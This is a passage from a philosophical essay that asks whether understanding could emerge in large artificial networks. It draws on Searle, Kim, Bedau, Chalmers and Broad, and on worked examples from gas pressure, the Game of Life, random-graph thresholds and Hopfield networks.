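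Five failures reduce confidence from 1/2 to 1/3, nine reduce it to 1/11, and the tenth reduces it to zero. A supporter who names no range can raise the threshold after every failure and stay as confident as before. This part of the criticism is that believers in emergence could commit to a range but usually don't.

Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), raised a similar objection to the "vital force" that some biologists had used to explain life. They objected that there were no testable laws about it. A gravitational field is also invisible, but physicists have testable laws for its strength and for how bodies move in it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanatory power "never resides in a concept" but only in the laws that contain it. Complexity might explain understanding if somebody found a definite way to measure complexity and a law connecting the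 two.

### Galaxies, weather and the missing threshold

If complexity were enough for understanding, we would expect galaxies to understand things. A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars has about as many stars as a brain has neurons. Each star attracts every other, which makes about 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ ÷ 2 = 5 × 10²¹ pairs. That is 50 million times the Churchlands' estimate of 10¹⁴ connections in a brain. The atmosphere has far more parts than either, and small disturbances in it can grow into storms, but nobody thinks the weather understands anything.

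The natural reply is that stars and air aren't organised in the right way. That is surely correct, but it gives up the claim that complexity is enough. Searle made a related point against strong AI in 1980, arguing that a theory of mind has to distinguish minds from stomachs, hurricanes and thermostats. He noted that, at some level of description, a stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answered that if this were true, strong AI could not hope to explain what is special about minds. A theory in which only complexity matters has the same defect, because it can't distinguish a brain from a galaxy.

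Another reader commenting on Heil's essay defends emergence by saying that consciousness occurs only when a system's complexity has enough "dimensionality". The reader adds that this level of complexity is far beyond our power to explain, "but the principle firmly holds". However, we can't know that the principle holds unless we can tell which systems have reached that level.

A prediction that a property will emerge can be justified even if it doesn't give the exact threshold. Cooks knew that water boils if it gets hot enough long before anyone had a thermometer, because they had seen it happen. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999) calls this inductive prediction. If a property has appeared every time a system had a certain microstructure, we can expect it in the next system with that microstructure, even if we have no idea why. In a theoretical prediction, we would derive the property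 from knowledge of the microstructure alone. The emergentists denied only that theoretical prediction was possible. Someone could therefore predict that understanding will emerge in machines without having a theory of why, but would need a record of similar cases.

### From brains to complex systems

The only uncontroversial cases of understanding are people and perhaps some other animals. Believers in emergence often reason that because brains are complex and understand, other complex systems, including machines, will understand too. But brains also consist of living cells, are products of evolution, control bodies that need food, and spend years learning. Since all these features occur together, the human case can't show which of them matter, and the same reasoning would lead us to expect understanding from anything made of living cells.

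Some evidence from brains suggests that the number of parts isn't decisive. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describes patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield whose epileptic seizures left them totally unconscious but still active. One went on playing the piano, another walked home through busy streets, and a third kept driving, sometimes through red lights. During a seizure, each patient had the same neurons as a few minutes earlier, and presumably almost the same connections. These cases concern consciousness, which may not be the same as understanding. Still, they suggest that a brain with its usual size and wiring can lack a mental feature because of what its parts are doing.

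Critics must concede that some physical organisation is sufficient for understanding, since brains have one, though nobody knows which of its features matter. Searle allows that Martians with a different brain chemistry might have minds, and compares this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. But brains give us no reason to expect understanding from every sufficiently complex system, just as leaves, which use sunlight to make sugar, give us no reason to expect the same from every sufficiently complicated chemical.

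Kim says that because we can predict conscious experience only inductively, our only hope of manufacturing it is to make a suitable physical duplicate of something we know to be conscious. The Churchlands' imaginary crowd, with its copied pathways, is closer to such a duplicate than a network that is merely large.

### What an explanation would have to contain

Kim also describes what it would take to explain a property in terms of a system's parts. He calls the procedure functional reduction, and it has three steps:

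1. Define the property by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes.
2. Find what fills that role in the system.
3. Explain how it does so, using a theory of the parts.

In Kim's example, a gene is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA fills this role, and they can explain how it carries and transmits the information.

The pressure of a gas is a case where the mathematics is short enough to follow. We can define pressure as whatever makes the gas push on each unit of area of its container, and push harder when somebody squeezes or heats it. Molecules hitting the walls fill this role. To see how, imagine *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, in a cube with sides of length *L*. A molecule that approaches one wall at speed *v*ₓ and bounces straight back changes its momentum by 2*mv*ₓ. It returns to that wall after crossing the box twice,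 which takes a time of 2*L*/*v*ₓ. Its average push is the change in momentum divided by the time, or *mv*ₓ²/*L*. The pressure is the total push of all the molecules divided by the wall's area, *L*². Since the molecules favour no direction, the average of *v*ₓ² is a third of the average squared speed, ⟨*v*²⟩. With *V* = *L*³ for the volume, this gives

*P* = *Nm*⟨*v*²⟩ / 3*V*.

A cubic metre of air at room temperature contains about 1.2 kilograms of molecules, which move at about 500 metres per second. The formula gives 1.2 × 500² ÷ 3 = 100,000 newtons per square metre, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. It also implies that halving the volume doubles the pressure if the molecules keep the same speeds.

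We can also use the theory to calculate how many molecules it takes to produce a steady pressure, whereas we have no comparable threshold for understanding. If *n* molecules hit the wall during a measurement, their combined push typically varies by a fraction of roughly 1/√*n*, which is 10% for a hundred hits and one part in a million for a trillion. Pressure is still emergent even though we can explain it this way, because no single molecule has a pressure.

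Kim contrasts this kind of explanation with a weaker argument about pain. Jones's C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) are firing, and everyone whose C-fibres are firing is in pain, so Jones is in pain. The conclusion may well be true, but the argument assumes what we wanted to explain, which is why this activity produces pain and not an itch. If we could define pain as a state that is caused by tissue damage and leads to avoidance, we could derive Jones's pain from that definition and facts about nerves and behaviour. "Sufficiently complex networks understand, this network is sufficiently complex, so it understands" has the same form as the C-fibre argument but less support, because people can report when they are in pain, while there is no agreed record of networks that understand.

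Trying to reduce understanding in Kim's way leads to a dispute at the first step, which is to define it. We might define understanding a story as a state that results from reading it and leads to correct answers, sensible inferences and suitable actions. Kim thinks that engineers can build machines with cognitive capacities such as inference and the use of information to guide behaviour, and arguably already have. If we accept such a definition, the remaining steps are for scientists, who would look for the activity that a story causes inside a language model and work out how that activity produces the answers.

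But Searle's room gives the right answers although, in his view, nothing in it understands Chinese. He would say that the definition leaves out understanding itself. The definition could include further conditions, such as causal ties to the things words refer to, or limits on how the system arrives at its answers. If understanding requires a conscious experience of meaning, however, Kim would expect the first step to fail, because he doubts that any causal role captures what an experience is like. He also admits that the line between what defines a property and what we merely know about it is vague and can shift. Two researchers could therefore agree about every computation inside a network and still disagree about whether it understands.

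*Functional reduction and emergence in the physical sciences* (2006) argues that Kim's model fails for a class of cases in physics that involve properties at different spatial levels. If so, completing the model's three steps is enough to answer the demand for an explanation, but it may not be necessary. A mechanism of the kind Machamer and colleagues describe could also be enough, as could the link between large-scale property and small-scale mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

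### Explanations that arrive later

Hempel and Oppenheim thought the emergentists had mistaken the limits of the science of their day for a feature of nature. They proposed that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the object into parts, and a list of the parts' attributes. It is emergent if the theory can't derive it from those attributes.

Their examples show why each choice matters. We can find the volume of a brick wall by adding up the volumes of its bricks, but not those of its molecules. To find the voltage of several batteries, we need to know how they are connected, since two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts end to end and 1.5 volts side by side. If a wire joins copper and zinc standing in sulphuric acid, only someone whose theory includes laws about batteries can predict that a current will flow. As theories improve, a property "may lose its emergent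 status tomorrow".

C. D. Broad believed that chemists could learn the properties of a compound only by studying samples of it. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that in 1871 Mendeleev had correctly described several properties of an undiscovered element and its compounds. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886.

Under this relative definition, calling understanding emergent means that present theories can't derive it from the parts. That is a gap in explanation, and treating it as a gap in reality would be a mistake. Hempel and Oppenheim also worried that the older, absolute doctrine encouraged scientists to give up looking for explanations. The philosopher Samuel Alexander had written in 1920 that the emergence of life "admits no explanation" and that investigators should accept it with "natural piety" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Still, redefining the word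 doesn't show that Alexander was wrong. We can ask whether some property would be underivable even from a complete and final theory of the parts, and our failure to derive it today doesn't settle that question.

Enthusiasts can fairly reply to critics that an explanation of understanding in networks may also come later, but the hope of a future explanation is not evidence for anything. Farmers could reasonably believe in inheritance centuries before anyone knew about DNA, because they could see that calves resembled their parents. With artificial networks, people disagree about whether there is any understanding to explain.

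### Searle's causal powers

Searle, too, needs to explain how understanding arises. He holds that brains produce it through their causal powers, and that any machine that understood would need powers equal to theirs. As he admits, this requirement is trivial, because anything that produces understanding must have the power to do so. But he doesn't identify the features of neurons that provide this power. One reply, which he attributes to Berkeley, was that engineers will eventually build devices with the right causal processes, whatever these turn out to be. Searle had no real objection, but he pointed out that this was no longer the claim that running a program is enough for understanding.

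Searle connects these powers with emergence in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He begins with features that a system has and its elements may lack. We can work out some of them, such as the shape and weight of a stone, from how the elements are arranged. To explain others, such as solidity, liquidity and transparency, we also need to know how the elements interact. Searle calls these causally emergent features, or "emergent1". A feature would be "emergent2" if it also had causal powers that those interactions couldn't explain. If consciousness were like that, neurons would produce it, but it would then act independently of them. Searle classes consciousness as emergent1 and says he can't think of anything that is emergent2. Kim is also sceptical of such powers, for reasons involving competition between mental and physical causes.

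For Searle, consciousness is emergent in the "utterly harmless sense" in which ice is solid, a phrase Robinson (2023) quotes in *Searle and Subjectivity*. The sense is harmless for ice because physicists can explain how molecules in a lattice resist pressure. Nobody can yet explain how neurons produce consciousness, which Searle says is as mysterious to us now as electromagnetism once was. When he classes consciousness with solidity, he is expressing confidence that such an explanation exists.

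He also thinks that even a perfect science of the brain wouldn't reduce consciousness the way physicists reduced heat. They redefined heat as the motion of molecules and treated the feeling of warmth as one of its effects. We could redefine pain as a pattern of neural activity in the same way, but that would leave out the feeling, which is what we wanted to understand. Searle considers this a harmless result of how we define our terms. Even so, consciousness would resist Kim's first step, which is easy to apply to solidity, so the comparison with ice is much less reassuring.

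Searle has one advantage over people who expect understanding to emerge in machines. We already know that humans understand, so he can safely say that something about the brain makes this possible. His claim that running a program could never be enough is harder to defend. Since he doesn't know which powers of the brain are relevant, he can't check whether a computer has them. He has to rely on the Chinese room, which doesn't rule out that the causal organisation of a running program may be exactly what produces understanding.

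### Might, will and has

People who say that understanding might emerge in an artificial network have the least to prove. They can point to brains, and to the lack of any accepted proof that a network couldn't be organised in the right way. They don't need to name a mechanism or a threshold, but we can't tell from their claim how likely understanding is to emerge or when to expect it.

The claim that understanding will emerge with scale is a prediction about the effect of more parameters, data and computation. A theory like the one for gas pressure could support it, as could a record of some agreed measure of understanding rising with scale, together with a reason to expect the trend to continue. Either way, the forecaster should give a rough range and say what result would prove the forecast wrong. We can learn little from brains about what happens when engineers enlarge a network.

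Someone who says that understanding has emerged is making a claim about a system that already exists. They need a definition of understanding and evidence that the system meets it. They don't need a forecast or, strictly speaking, a known mechanism. Good answers are part of the evidence, but people persuaded by Searle's argument will also want to know how the system produces them.

The lack of a known mechanism isn't enough to refute these claims either. To show that understanding won't emerge with scale, or hasn't yet, a critic needs evidence about what larger networks gain or what existing ones lack.

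Even conclusive evidence that a particular network understands wouldn't show that scale was responsible, because developers often change a network's training data and methods along with its size.

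## Weak emergence: surprising properties that can be derived

Weakly emergent properties can surprise even people who know every rule that the parts follow. Gas pressure, by contrast, has a full explanation but surprises nobody who knows that gases consist of moving molecules.

The requirement of simulation comes from *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997). Simulating a system means starting from its initial conditions, applying the rule for its parts step by step and looking at the result. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) requires only that truths about the high-level phenomenon be "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain." He recommends Bedau's paper as a discussion of the same notion, but some simple cases meet one definition and not the other.

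### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. All the cells change together, one step at a time, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours:

- A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

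One small pattern, the glider, has five living cells. Here it is over four steps, with living cells in black:

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three survive. Two dead cells, one directly above the bottom-left cell and one directly below the middle of the bottom row, each have exactly three living neighbours and come to life. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one further right. The pattern travels diagonally across the grid, although none of the rules is about movement and the cells themselves don't move.

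The rules are the same everywhere and at every step, so on an otherwise empty grid the glider must keep moving this way forever. We can work out, without running the simulation, that after four million steps it will be a million cells lower and a million cells further right.

Chalmers uses gliders as a clear example of weak emergence. Someone who has only read the rules may well not expect gliders, even though they follow straightforwardly from those rules. The glider's distant future isn't weakly emergent on Bedau's definition, because we can work it out from four steps and a short argument, however distant it is, instead of simulating every step. Bedau himself lists a lone glider among the patterns whose behaviour we can predict without a simulation.

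A property can also meet Bedau's definition of weak emergence without being surprising. Suppose we fill a large grid at random and ask whether the number of living cells will be odd or even after 500 steps. As far as anyone knows, we can find out only by running the 500 steps, so the answer is weakly emergent, but neither answer would surprise anybody. Bedau accepts trivial cases like this. He regards weak emergence as "the rule rather than the exception" and thinks the challenge for scientists is to find the interesting instances.

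Some other facts about the Game of Life can also be worked out without simulation. A square block of four living cells never changes, since each has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A completely full grid dies at once from overcrowding. But for the R pentomino, a column of three living cells with one more to the right of its top and another to the left of its middle, the only known way to tell whether it will grow forever is to run it. It spreads irregularly and sends out gliders before settling down after 1,103 steps. Apart from the escaped gliders, its remains fit into an area of 51 by 109 cells. The R pentomino and the glider have the same number of living cells and follow the same rules, so they behave differently only because their cells are arranged differently.

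Conway proved that suitable patterns of gliders can act as the logic gates of a computer that can run any program. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This rules out a general shortcut, but it doesn't show that any particular pattern lacks one. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation, but he thinks the evidence is good enough without one.

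In Conway's Game of Life, random grids that start half full thin out to about 3% alive. An approximation that tracks only the share of living cells, *p*, and treats neighbouring cells as independent gives a share of 28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*) after one step. Applying this formula repeatedly from *p* = 0.5 leads to about 37% alive. The estimate is too high because living cells form clumps, so neighbours aren't independent.

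Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, also found that a model built from the small-scale rules predicted poorly, whereas simple large-scale models predicted well after being fitted to simulation data. As the title suggests, Schmickl connects this with strong emergence. But the property is still weakly emergent, because a simulation gets the right answer from the rules alone. The model built from those rules predicted poorly because it is only an approximation.

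### In the world or in the observer

Surprise depends on the observer. Someone who has spent years with the Game of Life expects gliders. Chalmers accepts this consequence and calls emergence "a psychological property" that depends on what interests an observer and what they find hard to deduce.

Bedau thinks weak emergence is a fact about the system. Whether a property can be derived without simulation is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone has found such a derivation. A being with an enormously fast mind would finish the simulation sooner than we would, but would still have to run it. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) also argues that weak emergence involves a complex pattern of small-scale causes that exists in nature whether or not anyone thinks about it.

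According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson objected in 2013 that a definition of emergence based on what we can't derive can only concern our knowledge, and Epstein had earlier described Bedau's view as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the small scale and the large.

Bedau seems right that the length of a derivation doesn't depend on who is doing it. If there is no shortcut for the R pentomino, everyone has to go through the 1,103 steps. But people choose which large-scale states to ask about, and Chalmers is right that this choice affects what they call emergent.

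On either definition, calling a network's understanding weakly emergent doesn't explain how the network produces it. Bedau similarly concedes that evidence of weak emergence in consciousness wouldn't immediately dissolve all the philosophical puzzles about consciousness.

### Size under the wrong rules

Suppose we replace Conway's rules with a single rule that kills every cell. Whatever pattern we start with, the grid is empty after one step and stays empty, whether it has a hundred cells or a hundred trillion.

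Under Conway's rules, the size of the grid matters. A glider with a border of dead cells takes up a square of 25 cells. If we toss a fair coin for each cell, a given 25-cell square has a 1 in 2²⁵ chance, or about 1 in 34 million, of containing one particular glider. A grid of 10,000 cells will almost certainly not contain that glider at the start, but a grid of ten billion cells should contain about 300 copies. A larger grid gives a pattern more chances to occur, but the rules determine whether the pattern does anything. Under the rule that kills every cell, those 300 gliders would disappear after one step.

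### A sudden threshold with a full explanation

A property that appears abruptly as a quantity grows can still have an ordinary explanation. A random network is a useful example because the mathematics is short. If each pair of *N* nodes is linked with the same small probability *p*, each node has *c* = *p*(*N* − 1) links on average. When *c* is small, the network consists of many small clusters. *The structure and function of complex networks* credits Solomonoff and Rapoport, and independently Erdős and Rényi, with showing that as links become more common, a single giant cluster appears that contains a fixed share of all the nodes.

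Let *S* be that share. As *Modelling Epidemics on Networks* (2011) explains, a node is outside the giant cluster only if every other node either has no link to it or is outside the cluster too. For any one other node, the probability that it is linked to ours and belongs to the giant cluster is *pS*. The probability that this is true of none of the *N* − 1 others is

1 − *S* = (1 − *pS*)ᴺ⁻¹,

which for a large network is very close to exp(−*cS*). Therefore

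*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*).

The middle column below gives the solution to this equation for different values of *c*. The last column gives the average size of the cluster around a node outside the giant cluster, using the formula 1/(1 − *c* + *cS*) from *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*.

| Links per node, *c* | Share in the giant cluster, *S* | Average cluster size for other nodes |
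|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | Grows without limit as *N* grows |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

*A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows why the change is abrupt by graphing each side of the equation. The left side, *S*, is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side is a curve that starts at zero with a slope of *c* and then flattens out. If *c* is 1 or less, the curve starts no steeper than the line and falls below it, so they meet only at zero. If *c* is greater than 1, the curve first rises above the line but must cross it again because it never exceeds 1. This second crossing corresponds to the giant cluster.

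The same thing happens when we explore the network one link at a time. Each node we reach leads on average to *c* new ones, so we expect to find 1 + *c* + *c*² + … nodes in total. With *c* = 0.9 this adds up to 10, and with *c* = 0.99 to 100. When *c* is greater than 1, each round tends to be larger than the one before, and the search can continue until it reaches a large share of the network. A disease that spreads along the links can then cause an epidemic rather than a small outbreak.

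Someone who measured only *S* would see nothing until *c* passed 1 and might call the giant cluster unpredictable, but the average cluster size climbs well before then. Sudden jumps on language-model benchmarks raise a similar question about what researchers measure.

The number of nodes doesn't appear in the final equation. If *c* stays at 0.9, even a network of a hundred trillion nodes has no giant cluster. But if every pair of nodes has a fixed 1-in-1,000 chance of a link, each new node raises *c*, and a giant cluster starts to form at around 1,000 nodes. Someone watching could truthfully report that the cluster formed once the network was big enough, but it would have formed because the linking rule makes the average number of links per node rise with size.

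The arrangement of the links matters too. If we join three million nodes into separate triangles, each node has two links, which is the average in the last row of the table, but no cluster has more than three nodes.

### Memory in Hopfield's network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), John Hopfield asked whether the brain's ability to compute might partly be a "spontaneous collective consequence of having a large number of interacting simple neurons." He went on to specify how the neurons interact, so his explanation doesn't rest on size alone, though the phrase by itself sounds as if it does.

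Each of the *N* neurons in his model is either on (*V* = 1) or off (*V* = 0), and the connection between neurons *i* and *j* has a strength *Tᵢⱼ*. At random moments, a neuron adds up the strengths of its connections to all the neurons that are on. It turns on if the total is positive and off if the total is negative. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield sets the strengths to

*Tᵢⱼ* = Σₛ (2*Vᵢˢ* − 1)(2*Vⱼˢ* − 1),

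where *Vᵢˢ* is the state of neuron *i* in pattern *s*, and no neuron connects to itself. In other words, each pattern adds 1 to the connection between two neurons that are in the same state and subtracts 1 if their states differ.

Suppose six neurons store the single pattern 111000, and we start the network at 110000. The third neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2 and turns on, while the last three each receive −2 and stay off. The network now holds the full pattern and stops changing. Hopfield's own example is a memory that recovers a complete journal reference from one author's name and the year.

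He explains why this works with a quantity that he treats like the energy of a physical system:

*E* = −½ Σ *TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ*,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different neurons, counted in both directions. If neuron *i* changes its state by Δ*Vᵢ*, the energy changes by

Δ*E* = −Δ*Vᵢ* Σⱼ *TᵢⱼVⱼ*.

A neuron turns on only when the sum on the right is positive and turns off only when it is negative, so every change lowers *E*. In the six-neuron example, *E* falls from −1 to −3. Since the network has a finite number of states, *E* can't keep falling forever, and the network must eventually settle. We can know this without a simulation, though we may need one to find where a particular network will settle.

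A memory is a low point in the energy of the whole network, and the surrounding states lead down to it. No single neuron contains a memory, and neither does any single connection, because each connection's strength combines contributions from all the stored patterns.

The same mathematics explains why the network can hold only a limited number of patterns. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct state with an average strength of *N*/2. The other *n* − 1 patterns add random interference of about √((*n* − 1)*N*/2). For 100 neurons, the push is 50, and the interference is about 14 with 5 patterns and about 26 with 15. In Hopfield's simulations, networks of 100 neurons almost always kept 5 patterns intact. With 15, about half the patterns survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. He put the limit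 at about 0.15*N* patterns. Continuing to add patterns beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable unless the network can forget old ones.

For a given error rate, the number of patterns a network can store grows in proportion to *N*, so a network with ten times as many neurons can hold about ten times as many memories. We can predict this benefit of size because we know the storage rule. Hopfield also tried networks of 30 neurons with random connections. They usually settled too, and over 50 trials a particular network would end up in one of only two or three states. But those states weren't memories, because nobody had stored anything in them, and the same would be true of a larger random network.

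Many details of the model matter little. When Hopfield replaced every connection strength with +1 or −1, depending on its sign, the network still worked, with about a third less capacity. The parts don't have to be neurons either. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes how such networks have been used to model how cells take on specialised types and how molecules assemble themselves.

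### More is different

The title of the physicist P. W. Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) has become a slogan for the view that large systems have properties of their own. Anderson fully accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denies that people who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the universe. He thinks each level of organisation requires new concepts, so chemistry isn't just applied physics and psychology isn't just applied biology.

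His first example is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. According to quantum mechanics, the nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out. This happens about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule spends equal time in each orientation, consistent with the laws of physics, which are the same for both. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and those that organisms make all twist the same way and never flip. A large crystal can have a positive and a negative end, and would take longer than the age of the universe to reverse by chance.

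Physicists call this broken symmetry, because a large object can stay lopsided even though the laws governing its parts favour neither side. They can explain why size matters so much: bigger and heavier structures take much longer to flip.

Anderson adds that such changes become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts. The same is true of the random network. In a network of a million nodes with *c* exactly 1, the largest cluster has on the order of 10,000 nodes, or 1% of the total, so the change at the threshold is slightly gradual. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, uses such limits to argue that emergence is compatible with deduction. He takes emergent behaviour to be new compared with that of the parts and robust against changes in the details, and argues that we can sometimes deduce it by letting the number of parts grow without limit.

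Such a deduction can take decades. Anderson notes that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed 30 years before they explained superconductivity, the ability of some metals to conduct electricity without resistance. The mechanism existed before anyone identified it, as it did for protein synthesis in 1953.

Anderson's essay gives little support to forecasts about larger networks. He expects that working upwards from the parts to the behaviour of the whole will be "all but impossible", though working downwards from the whole to its parts can be fruitful. Predicting that a larger network will understand requires working upwards. He also warns that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in living things and cultures.

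### Predicting the large scale without the details

Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that we may be able to predict a large system if we don't need every detail, even when only simulation can give us the full behaviour. They studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut can predict it in full detail.

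Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for ways to coarse-grain these systems by replacing each block of cells with a single cell. The simpler rule for the blocks had to match the original system exactly, whereas the equations for a fluid match only approximately. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for some deeper reason or because their computers weren't powerful enough.

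Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and colour a block black only if all three cells are black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate, so we can predict when a long one will disappear without following the patterns around it.

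The result for rule 110 is less impressive. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can be present at the start, but rule 110 never produces it. If we mark only the blocks with this sequence, every mark disappears after one step of the coarse description and none returns. This prediction is always correct, but we learn almost nothing from it about what rule 110 is doing, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. Their more informative example, rule 146, may have a shortcut even in full detail, since nobody has proved otherwise.

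They do show that a system can have a useful coarse description even when there is no shortcut to predicting its details. If each cell holds both a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that the probability of finding some coarse description approaches 1 as the blocks of cells get larger.

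A network with billions of weights may therefore have a fairly simple explanation at the right level. But a simple description doesn't necessarily answer our question, as the marks in rule 110 illustrate. To explain understanding this way, researchers would need to find variables that both predict what the network does and relate to understanding.

### What each side can claim

The two rules of Conway's Game of Life allow a working computer, though few people who read them would see that. A property can be surprising even when the rules fully explain it. Critics sometimes say they can't see how multiplying and adding numbers could ever amount to understanding, but that doesn't show that it couldn't.

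These cases give much less support to the view that understanding comes from size. More nodes can produce a giant cluster if the linking rule makes *c* rise with *N*, and more neurons can hold more memories if something sets their connections correctly. The mechanism is always in the rules and the organisation, and size matters only through them. Explaining the effect of size in trained networks would likewise require showing how training organises a large network differently from a small one.

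A language model is a program, so anyone who has its weights, its input and the random numbers used to choose its words can derive its output by running it. Its abilities are therefore at most weakly emergent, however surprising they are. Someone who believes that a model's understanding couldn't be deduced even from complete knowledge of its workings is claiming that this understanding is strongly emergent.

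## Strong emergence and the case of consciousness

C. D. Broad gave strong emergence its best-known statement in 1925. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict its behavior from a description of its construction and some general knowledge of springs and solid bodies. Broad thought silver chloride was different because, so far as anyone then knew, no general law connected the properties of silver and chlorine to those of the compound. What chemists learned from a sample of silver chloride therefore applied only to other samples of it.

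If we can't predict a whole's properties from its parts, the calculation may simply be too hard for us. To exclude that possibility, Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel can't predict what silver chloride is like. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce from the structure of atoms that ammonia contains three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom and dissolves readily in water. But it still couldn't deduce ammonia's smell. At most, it could predict certain changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves behind it.

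Broad concluded that special laws, which he called "trans-ordinal", must link the levels. Under such a law, whenever parts of certain kinds have a certain arrangement, the whole has a certain property. Nobody can derive this law from the laws that govern the parts. He admitted that chemistry and breathing might only seem to need trans-ordinal laws because our knowledge of small structures or our mathematics is poor. He thought smells and colours would need them even if our knowledge and mathematics were perfect.

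He was right to be cautious about chemistry. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together, and others extended the approach to larger molecules. Yates (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Emergence*, uses water to show what changed. Water boils at 100°C, while the chemically similar hydrogen sulphide boils at about −60°C. The shape of a water molecule leaves one side slightly positive and the other slightly negative, so neighbouring molecules attract one another strongly. If chemistry had involved strong emergence, water might have been just as cohesive without this attraction, and physicists would have wrongly predicted that it should be a gas at room temperature.

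The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) that the movement rested on no philosophical mistake and ended because of these advances. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, reply that philosophers had been attacking it all along. Some of Broad's critics asked, for instance, why he thought we could deduce how billiard balls collide but not how chemicals react, since we learn the laws of motion from experience too. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute McLaughlin's account of why people abandoned emergentism, but they don't contest his further claim that chemical properties aren't emergent. After the success of quantum chemistry, Broad's remaining example of emergence is the smell of ammonia, which is a fact about conscious experience.

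### Consciousness as the one clear case

Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower-level domain it arises from. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it feels like to be that system.

Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that facts about consciousness don't follow from physical facts alone. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. And there seems to be no contradiction in the idea of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. He still thinks that duplicating someone's brain state would duplicate their experience, but only because our world has additional basic laws connecting the two. He believes a sufficiently powerful mind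 could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics, from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness.

These extra laws help with a problem in Broad's account. Kim (2009) points out in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* that, according to Broad, the parts and the laws governing them completely determine an emergent property, yet the archangel can't deduce the property from them. But the archangel can deduce whatever logically follows, so Broad seems to be saying that the property both does and doesn't follow from the same facts. Chalmers avoids the contradiction by including the linking laws among the things that determine experience. As a result, the physical facts and laws alone no longer determine whether anyone is conscious.

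Physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, reject both of his reasons. As Yates explains, some of them think that pain is a physical state of the brain, and that our special way of thinking about pain hides this from us, much as Lois Lane doesn't realise that Clark Kent is Superman. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), a summary of her 2021 book, Wilson denies that a scientist who has never seen red could know every physical fact. If experiences are physical, some physical facts are about what experiences are like, and a person may have to undergo an experience to learn them.

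Neither reply explains why a particular pattern of neural activity feels like anything. But Chalmers's arguments rely heavily on what we can conceive, and failing to notice a contradiction doesn't prove there isn't one, as Feng showed with Goldbach's conjecture. Whether consciousness is strongly emergent remains an open question, even for the human brain.

Hilbert and Sartenaer quote McLaughlin as saying that any mental properties "that admit of functional analysis are likewise nonemergent." So if we can define understanding by its causal role, it needs no extra law, and strong emergence is relevant only if understanding also requires conscious experience.

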